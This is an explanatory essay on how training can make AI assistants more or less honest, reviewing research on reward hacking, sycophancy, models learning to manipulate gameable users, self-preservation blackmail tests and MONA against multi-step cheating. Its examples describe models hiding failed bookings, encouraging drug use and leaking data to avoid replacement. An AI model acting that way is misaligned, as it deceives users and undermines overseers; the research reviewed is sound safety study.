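OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes several rules about manipulation. The assistant must never steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". OpenAI counts psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. The assistant also must not try to increase OpenAI's revenue. If a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the free plan covers their needs, the assistant should tell them that the free plan is enough. A section added in October 2025 discourages language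 that could make a user emotionally reliant on the assistant, which would be a way of exploiting loneliness.

The false answer about the hiking boots breaks a separate rule against lying, which also covers deliberately omitting facts that would change a user's understanding. The rule is a default that developers can explicitly override, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception. OpenAI also lets businesses steer users to some extent. In one of its examples, a store tells its assistant not to bring up other stores and to redirect customers who ask about them to its own products, and OpenAI wants the assistant to comply.

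These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise updates from December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about what a model can do. Neither summary lists a change to the rules on manipulation.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic treats honesty as part of being ethical and generally ranks it above helpfulness. It wants Claude to speak frankly and to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles, but the current one explains the reasons for them because Anthropic expects a model that understands a principle to apply it better in unforeseen situations.

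Documents like these leave a lot of room for interpretation. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 queries that set such principles against one another. They found thousands of cases where the principles contradicted each other or were ambiguous. Models from different companies also made different trade-offs. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

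### From a constitution to a character

Maiya and colleagues developed an open method for training a model to take on a character described in a short constitution. They used it to train 11 personas in each of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The persona closest to what the shop needs is "flourishing", a candid assistant that tells hard truths. They also trained a sycophantic persona and a "misaligned" one that disguises harmful advice as help.

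The first stage of training teaches a model to prefer a second model's in-character answers to its own. The researchers wrote several questions to bring out the character for each statement in the constitution, used a larger model to generate more, and added a general set of prompts. The second stage trains the model on its own reflections and conversations with itself. The model answered ten reflective prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each, and held 2,000 conversations. These texts added details about the character that the constitution had left open.

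The first stage uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, training reduces

−log σ(β × m), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here m is the rise in the preferred answer's log-probability since training began, minus the rise in the rejected answer's. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1 and added two terms to keep training stable and improve generalisation.

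DPO can act on rare behaviour much faster than RL can. Take the assistant with two possible replies again, and suppose every pair sets an honest answer about the boots against a false one. Leaving out the extra terms, each pair lowers the log-odds of the false answer by

η × β × σ(−βm).

Unlike the RL update, the DPO update has no factor of p(1 − p), so it doesn't fade as the false answer becomes rare. DPO would reduce the false answer from 2% to 1 in 10,000 in about 120/η steps. RL that gave the honest answer an extra 0.4 of reward would need about 25,000/η steps for the same reduction, because the assistant would produce fewer false answers to learn from as training went on.

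The choice of questions matters, though. In Maiya and colleagues' method, the model being trained writes the rejected answers. If it were already honest about the boots 98% of the time, only one pair in 50 would teach it anything about lying, and the same improvement would take about 6,200/η steps. Questions that tempt the model to lie would make more of the pairs useful. Maiya and colleagues found that adding questions related to the constitution made this stage much more efficient.

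### Did the character change?

A model's description of its own personality is only weakly related to how people perceive that personality. Maiya and colleagues therefore measured *revealed preferences*. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen, and then gave it an ordinary user message. Another model judged which trait the answer showed. The researchers used 25,000 answers to score about 150 traits.

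Training on a constitution for a "loving" persona raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits from 0.44 to 0.87, so the models had moved towards the same character. Traits opposed to the constitution also became less common, although it described only the behaviour the researchers wanted. The flourishing persona emphasised ethics more and sycophancy less than the loving one, which was gentler. A shop that asked only for warmth might therefore get an assistant that was kind to customers but still flattered them.

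To test whether the new character was more than an act, the researchers used eight versions of an instruction telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A separate classifier then tried to identify the intended persona from the answers. On average across the models, it did so more reliably when the persona came from character training than from a system prompt or *activation steering*, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs.

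In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model had to continue when the user asked for more. Going along with the earlier answer would have meant slipping out of character. These are the classifier's F1 scores, where 1 means it recognised every persona correctly:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer pairs only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
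| Answer pairs and self-description | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The classifier detects a way of talking, however, and an assistant can sound candid while misleading someone. Maiya and colleagues say that their training changes manner more than content. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the flourishing persona scored 3 points below the original Llama model, 7 points below the original Qwen model and about the same as the original Gemma model. Candour didn't make the models more accurate, though the lower scores don't show that they lied more, since a model can repeat a misconception without lying.

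The misaligned persona, whose constitution called for advice that seems helpful but may mislead, scored 8 to 19 points lower than the original models. The method can evidently change what a model tells people, and a developer could also use it to make a deceptive assistant.

### Training on documents about the model

Developers can also train a model on documents that describe how it behaves, without showing it examples of the behavior. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two large collections of such documents. One described Claude as often reward hacking, which means getting high reward by defeating the purpose of a task, and the other described it as never doing so. The researchers then gave the trained models tasks that invited reward hacking, such as writing a persuasive phone review, where exaggerating features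 or playing down known faults counted as a hack.

| | No added documents | "Claude reward hacks" | "Claude never reward hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, largest model in a series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, largest model in a series | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku model | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

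Even the favourable documents made the models reason about reward more often. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of the documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. In the same way, a shop that taught its assistant "honesty earns the best ratings in the long run" might inadvertently teach it to care about ratings.

The documents also affected flattery. When users described their politics before asking a political question, the Haiku model agreed with them more often after reading that Claude reward hacks, and less often after reading that it doesn't. (The researchers had given it a little RL that rewarded only the format of its answers.) In the cheating tasks, the unfavourable documents increased deception, but the favourable ones didn't reduce it.

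More realistic training afterwards weakened all these effects and almost entirely removed the extra deception. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and their collections were very large, at 92 million tokens or more.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used documents to influence what a model learns from later examples. They wrote two explanations for the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One was a liking for affordable things, and the other was a liking for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first explanation and another copy on documents about the second, then trained both on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

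This strongly supports one part of the disposition-centred account. Both copies learned from the same examples with the same fine-tuning objective, but they generalised differently because of the text they were trained on earlier. The final stage was imitation, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much that earlier text matters when RL rewards one of the two behaviours more.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking confidential data. They compared their method with training on examples that included written reasoning:

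| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The examples were simple conversations in which the model had no tools and no job to lose, so the improvement carried over to a very different setting. The advantage of reading the documents first may shrink with more data. On Qwen3-32B, training on the examples with reasoning caught up when the researchers used many more of them, and both methods brought the rate close to zero.

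Kutasov and colleagues suggest why documents help. When a situation falls outside a model's safety training, they think the model reverts to what it learned in pretraining about how AIs act in similar stories, many of which are about dangerous AIs. In one of their scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This is relevant to a shop that gives its assistant its own name, although a single fictional scenario can't show that a new name would make the assistant less honest with customers.

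Training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut its rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described difficult but ordinary conversations and narrated the AI's thinking as it decided how to respond, and none were about blackmail. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training also targeted harmless behaviour, which is a much easier test than training that rewards harmful behaviour.

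### Do reasons work better than examples?

Kutasov and colleagues also compared different kinds of examples. Their tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 a goal it could achieve by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations. They then produced examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning. To get these, they generated the answers with added instructions, such as to be "deeply opposed to deception", and removed the instructions before training.

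| Training data | Average rate of unethical actions |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Declining similar temptations | 15% |
| Declining them and explaining why | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

In the training data in the last row, the user is tempted to break a rule and the model only has to give good advice. This training used a twenty-eighth as much text as the training in the row above. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, whereas training on scenarios resembling the test mostly improved performance on that test.

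For the shop, this suggests training the assistant on conversations in which a salesperson asks whether to tell a customer about a leak and gets a thoughtful answer that explains what the customer stands to lose. Those conversations might improve the assistant's honesty more than another thousand correct answers about boots would.

Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better, and without that step the rate of unethical actions rose from about 1% to 19%. The rewriting could have improved the explanation, the recommendation and the tone at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the reasons themselves.

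Li and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, using three sets of guidelines built around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added more detailed rules to match the second in length. Both additions made models behave better in the email-agent test.

Explanations had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. The shop's assistant could do the same by citing "don't alarm customers unnecessarily" as a reason to hide the leak. That reading would be harder to justify if the rule came with an explanation that it exists to help customers make good decisions.

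### How close do these tests come to manipulation?

Most of these experiments arguably measure something other than manipulation. Trait scores and persona classifiers measure how a model talks, while questions about the constitution measure what it claims to believe. The answers to those questions also depend on wording. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5. But they also found that models which remembered more of the constitution tended to blackmail less, so what a model knows about its rules has some relation to what it does.

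The blackmail and email-agent tests measure serious actions, but a model that refuses every chance to blackmail an engineer could still routinely flatter people. Someone who is being blackmailed knows it, whereas a customer who wrongly believes the boots are waterproof has no idea that anything is wrong. In the tests, the model also usually stands to be replaced or to fail at its goal, while the shop's assistant only has to disappoint a customer who hopes for good news.

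Hu and colleagues' measures of flattery and deception are the closest to a test of manipulation, and the favourable documents reduced one but left the other unchanged. Kutasov and colleagues' assessment covers many kinds of misbehaviour, so its overall score can improve even if a model still misleads users.

A direct test would ask an assistant the same customer questions before and after character training and check its claims against the shop's records of returned boots. The test would have to be large to detect rare lies. If the trained assistant lied once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations would find no lies about 90% of the time, and the shop would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Lies this rare would hardly matter to customers at first, but training on thumbs-up ratings could make them more common.

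## What happens when training rewards manipulation?

Training can make rare lies more common when the feedback is *gameable*, meaning that a model can win approval through harmful or deceptive behaviour. The shop's thumbs-ups are gameable for answers about leaks, but much less so for answers about colour, because customers can check the colour before they rate the answer.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on gameable feedback to see what the models would learn (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, November 2024). This is an early result, and the models were small. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training.

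### Thumbs-ups from simulated users

The researchers built four kinds of conversation:

| Setting | Situation | What wins approval |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing | Encouragement |
| Booking assistance | The model tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Advice that leads the user to try it, because they then enjoy it |
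| Political questions | A user asks a question that reveals their politics | Agreement |

Other language models played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The current model held a new batch of conversations.
2. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
3. They trained the model to make the first group more likely and the second less likely. They used a method called KTO, which learns from single labelled answers and doesn't need pairs.

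They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

Before this training, Llama behaved well in most conversations, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model praised the plan and suggested how to avoid getting caught. When users asked for advice about taking a harmful action, the model learned to leave out the risks, and users took the action much more often.

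The booking conversations most resemble the question about the boots. The user can't see that the tool has failed and gives feedback before finding out. The trained model sometimes claimed the booking had gone through. At other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea or kept asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong.

### How did rare behaviour spread so quickly?

The two-reply calculation suggested that training takes a very long time to strengthen a rare lie. Williams and colleagues were also surprised, because their method discovers new behaviour only by random sampling. They suggest the method is good at picking up small differences between answers that are all acceptable at first.

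Selecting only the best-rated answers also makes the model learn manipulation faster. Suppose the shop samples 160 conversations and labels the ten best-rated as thumbs-up. If three of the 160 contain the false answer and get the highest ratings, the false answer appears in about 2% of the sampled conversations but 30% of the examples that training reinforces.

A lie with a probability of 1 in 10,000 probably wouldn't appear in the sample. Training would have to reach it through milder answers, such as the evasive "hikers love them".

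### Singling out the users who reward it

In the first experiments, every user gave gameable feedback. That is unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would prefer a difficult truth. The researchers therefore mixed gameable users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, with users whose profiles described them as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat everyone else appropriately. To see why, suppose the shop's false answer raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 0.4 with trusting customers, who make up 2% of the total, and lowers it by 0.4 with everyone else. Lying to all customers would lose 0.384 thumbs-ups per conversation on average, whereas lying only to the trusting ones would gain 0.008, so the optimal policy is to lie only to them.

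The cue can be unrelated to gullibility. In another version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. Williams and colleagues think describing a user as gullible may make a model more careful at first.

They also ran a version in which both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the later conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with users who wouldn't reward the harm. The model therefore targeted gameable users much less precisely without a clear cue.

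### Why did the usual tests miss it?

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. Training on gameable feedback often had no effect on the scores. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

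The habits did carry over to some new situations. For example, a model trained only on action advice also lied about bookings. The public tests seem to have missed the problem because quiz questions and comments on poems are too unlike the conversations in which the model had learned to manipulate. Reading a few conversations wouldn't reliably reveal it either. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none with a gameable user.

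OpenAI had a similar blind spot in April 2025, when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that its offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, largely because users in a live comparison liked it. That comparison relied partly on thumbs-ups, which the update had also added to the training reward, so it couldn't distinguish good answers from answers that users merely liked.

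OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made answers "overly supportive but disingenuous", and that it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the later account, it also committed to add sycophancy tests and block launches over concerns about behaviour, even when the numbers look good. The episode shows that the failure can reach a product used by hundreds of millions of people, though it wasn't a controlled test of training on thumbs-up ratings.

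### Two remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety examples to every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only slightly. The model did look safer on the public tests, so a developer relying on them would have thought the remedy was working. The safety examples covered different conversations, so the model may have learned to behave well in those without changing how it treated gameable users.

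The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. Different versions of the filter judged harm with a simple question, a set of written principles or a five-point scale. Another version used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let much of this steering through, even though its input showed that the tool had failed and its instructions counted hiding an error as deception. Similarly, a shop that filtered out false claims about waterproofing might end up with an assistant that changes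 the subject whenever a customer mentions rain.

The filter had a different weakness with therapy talk and political questions. It removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model trained on the remaining borderline ones and extrapolated from them, so it still produced clearly harmful answers.

### Reasoning that defends the harm

Williams and colleagues then asked a trained model to reason in writing before it answered, which it had not done during training. In one conversation, a man has been off methamphetamine for three days and fears he'll lose his job if he can't stay awake. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job and told him to take some. When his profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model warned him about relapse. The model answered no when asked in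 general whether recommending drug use is ever excusable.

The written reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it almost never led the model to reconsider. The researchers call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning that justifies an action the model is already inclined to take.

This resembles the assistant that still aims to help but has learned something false about what people want. It also fits Turner's view that training can strengthen a behaviour without making reward the model's goal. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers had to use an extreme prompt to get more than vague justifications. A safer conclusion is that a developer who searched the reasoning for an admission of bad intent would usually find concern for the user instead.

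### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used feedback that didn't explicitly favour deception. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source. The feedback came from GPT-4o-mini, which played an audience of 20 people choosing between two messages at a time.

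In one form of training, the model learned to imitate the winning messages. In the other, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of bad behaviour. These are the percentages it flagged:

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen, winners | Qwen, winners and comments | Llama before | Llama, winners | Llama, winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
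| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the rates rose, but the relative figures make some changes sound larger than they are. El and Zou report a 14% rise in Llama's sales misrepresentation, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. They ran the check three times, and in two of the runs it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training. The increase in the average comes entirely from the third run.

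Qwen's disinformation on social media had the largest relative increase, 189%, rising from 1.66% to 4.79%, and the change was consistent across runs. Llama's disinformation fell in the same setting, from 7.78% to 6.64% with one method and 5.53% with the other. Its posts still became more popular, so competing for this audience evidently didn't always lead models to invent more facts.

The measures are also narrow. The disinformation check flags any number that isn't in the source, so it would flag a correct figure from elsewhere but miss a false claim without numbers. Populist language can be crude without deceiving anyone.

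The results also depended on who was in the audience. Members of the first audience were described by short character biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Sales misrepresentation and populism still rose, by an average of 18% and 19% in relative terms. The average change in election disinformation was zero, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

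They also showed real people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This is good evidence that the training made pitches more appealing to humans, but not much evidence about deception, because at a rate of 2.6% only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained any.

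### How gameable is ordinary feedback?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a bias towards agreement in three collections of real human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

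When users made unjustified claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection designed to represent diverse values. How easily feedback can be gamed therefore depends a lot on who gives it and what they are asked to judge.

AI judges can introduce the same problem by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. They didn't mention sycophancy, but Claude's instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with these instructions and another with instructions favouring the opposite value.

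After 1,000 steps, the models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for the opposite instructions and 37.9% for neutral ones. The gap between the first two grew from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to 3 points, as the optimisation-pressure reply predicts. But the researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and with 20 random values, the effect went in both directions.

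Giving a model a short profile of the user, without any training, had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Many models already adapt their honesty to the person, and training on user feedback can strengthen this tendency.

Companies have also trained models on the reactions of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta rewarded a chatbot for answers likely to receive a heart, as well as for helpfulness and safety. Users give hearts to about one message in 1,000. In a live test, the version with the strongest reward for hearts received 28% more hearts, but its tone became more bubbly and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began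 adding "Bye! Sending Love!" to its answers. This is hardly manipulation, but it shows a model learning to win a reaction without being more useful.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, updates its Composer model from users' responses as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to ask unnecessary questions before risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This is much like talking a user out of a booking. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get something done. That is plausible for code, which users can check by running it, but less so for flattery.

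### Rewarding profit

Rewards other than human feedback can also favour deception. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to bargain over everyday goods such as rice and soap. They rewarded the model only for its share of the gains from a deal, not for honesty, and used a penalty to keep it close to the original model.

Another AI model scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness). Training the model as a buyer lowered its score by 0.35, and training it as a seller lowered it by up to 0.72. With one training method, the trained seller charged so much that the average buyer paid more than the goods were worth to them. Honesty also fell when the researchers tested the models on more expensive goods.

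Bargaining gives both sides an obvious reason to mislead, and some of what the judge penalised, such as hinting at a higher minimum price, is common among human negotiators. The trained seller gained mainly by making aggressive offers. Without written messages, the seller still pushed prices up, though it closed far fewer deals. The trained buyer's advantage almost disappeared without them, so the buyer depended on what it said.

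*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found less of an effect. Training models to favour a company did not significantly increase lying when they had an incentive to lie but no instruction to. Training them on the most honest of several answers did reduce lying. The study used only a few models, a modest number of conversations and a light form of training, so it could easily have missed a small increase.

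### How much does the objective explain?

The objective-centred account predicts the direction of most of these changes. Its best evidence is the filtered booking assistant. After the researchers blocked one way of avoiding admitting the error, training produced another, which is the kind of unforeseen behaviour the account leads us to expect.

A causal influence diagram is less useful for predicting the size of the effect, because it would show a path through the customer's beliefs in both the booking conversations and the sales experiment. In the booking conversations, admitting the error reliably lost approval, so nearly all the available gain came from hiding it. In the sales experiment, an honest pitch could win by being better written, and false pitches were too rare to decide many contests. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would have to estimate how much more reward a deceptive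 answer gets than an honest one.

Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems and told the simulated users what to reward. Their booking tool always failed, and they describe the rewards in the action-advice setting as unrealistic. Their results therefore show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. They argue that the 2% experiment makes realism less important, because a model can learn to manipulate even if only a small minority of users are gameable. The argument is strong when a model can recognise that minority, but the profiles in the experiment made this easy, and real users' weaknesses are usually less obvious.

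The experiments used simulated raters, not real users, but the paper cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human evaluators' feedback taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. So the basic effect doesn't depend on simulated raters, though the extreme advice in therapy conversations might.

The disposition-centred account also predicts that rewarded behaviour will become more common, so these experiments don't favour either account. They are evidence against relying on ordinary safety training, which failed within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. But Williams and colleagues didn't test a model with character training for honesty, so their results don't show whether such a model would resist RL that rewards breaking the rules it has learned.

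## Does removing the reward for manipulation remove the behaviour?

The answer depends on when the reward disappears and what replaces it. The shop might never train on thumbs-ups, so the incentive is absent from the start. It might train on them for a year and stop once it discovers that the assistant misleads customers, after the habit has formed. Or it might keep the thumbs-ups and subtract points whenever a filter catches a false claim, which penalises only some of the behaviour.

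### A recommender with no reward for changing tastes

Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated news service to test path-specific objectives, which give no credit for effects that come from changing a user's preferences. The simulation, taken from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who click on a recommended article become more likely to return, and all users grow more interested in the kinds of article they see.

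A population of small neural networks learns to predict what each user will click on. Every ten steps, copies of the best performers replace the worst. The researchers applied the path-specific objective to this selection step, scoring each network as though users' preferences had developed naturally. They tried three versions of natural development: preferences stayed fixed, developed under random recommendations, or drifted according to a simple rule.

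The researchers ran the simulation with 100 random seeds. All three versions slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and the version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Users' loyalty to the service changed about as much as before, which the researchers wanted because they considered it legitimate to win loyalty with good recommendations.

Preferences still drifted under the new objective, as they did even under random recommendations. Accurate recommendations shifted them faster than random ones, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. The new objective could remove only the extra drift that came from rewarding drift.

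### How selection can bring an incentive back

Changing users' tastes was rewarded in the simulation even though each network learns only to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues explain this by separating three properties of an incentive. It is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. Training on immediate results can hide an incentive that is still present.

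They demonstrated this with a game that a learner plays against its past self. Cooperating loses half a point in the current round and gains one point in the next. Constant cooperation earns an average of 0 per round, and constant defection earns −0.5. A learner trained only on the current round should defect, and ordinary policy gradient learners almost always did. When the researchers trained many learners side by side and repeatedly copied the most successful, the learners often cooperated, although each still trained only on its current reward.

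In the news service, the equivalent of cooperating is changing users now so that they are easier to predict later. Selection made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made them change users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on weak models could have missed it. The shop could create the same problem by training its assistants on immediate thumbs-ups and then copying whichever version had the best ratings over a month, because this would favour an assistant that made customers less critical on their next visit.

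Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so when a learner changes its users, the next learner gets the benefit. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection, although in one setting learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in the news service.

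Farquhar and colleagues found that context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end. Varied audiences kept the networks from fitting any one audience too closely. This made the networks more accurate, and greater accuracy led to more drift. Context swapping also weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because each learner eventually returns to users it has already influenced.

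These results complicate the case for preventing manipulation by designing the objective. The selection procedure changed what the system learned to do, even though the reward for each prediction stayed the same. A designer who wants to remove an incentive therefore has to examine every stage that favours some models over others, including the choice of which version to launch.

### Judging each step before its results are known

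A conversation gives an assistant more room for long schemes than a list of articles does. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", addresses schemes in which several steps earn a high reward only in combination.

Ordinary RL gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, including those many steps later. MONA scores each step separately:

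score = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The overseer may think far ahead, but must not base the approval on what happens afterwards. A causal influence diagram of this setup has no path from the action through later states to the score, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on those states. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement of the current step.

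The researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL on three tasks:

| Task | Way to cheat | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct tests that are trivially easy to pass | High scores on its own tests, poor programs | Lower scores on its own tests, better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hint at the nationality in the summary | Better decisions than possible without the nationality | About the best decisions possible without it |
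| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two | Cheated 91.5% of the time | Never cheated |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third used a small grid world. The grid-world percentages come from data released with MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used that data to confirm the original result.

In the two language tasks, both methods gave the same reward for each step. They differed only in whether a reward for the second step could reinforce the first. The models trained with MONA also tried multi-step cheats during training, but didn't learn them. This is strong evidence for the objective-centred account in its most favourable case, where training never rewards the scheme.

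MONA would make it harder for the shop's assistant to learn to undermine a customer's confidence over 20 conversations, because each message would have to look useful to an overseer who doesn't know what the customer later buys. It wouldn't prevent the lie about the boots, which takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues say in *MONA* that their method can't solve sycophancy of this kind, and concede that a model with an established character may pursue schemes that its RL training doesn't encourage.

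### What the protection costs

MONA gives up some reward by design. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who couldn't foresee the value of such a move wouldn't approve it, so it would be hard to teach with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate, and didn't recommend it for the much less capable systems of early 2025.

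Checking the overseer's forecasts against results might improve them, but it can also bring back cheating. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the model in training learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to it.

Delayed ratings reduce the reward for the simple lie, but they also make approval depend on results, so the shop's assistant could gain by influencing the customer before the rating. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep results out of the approval and use other methods against one-step deception, such as giving overseers better tools for checking answers.

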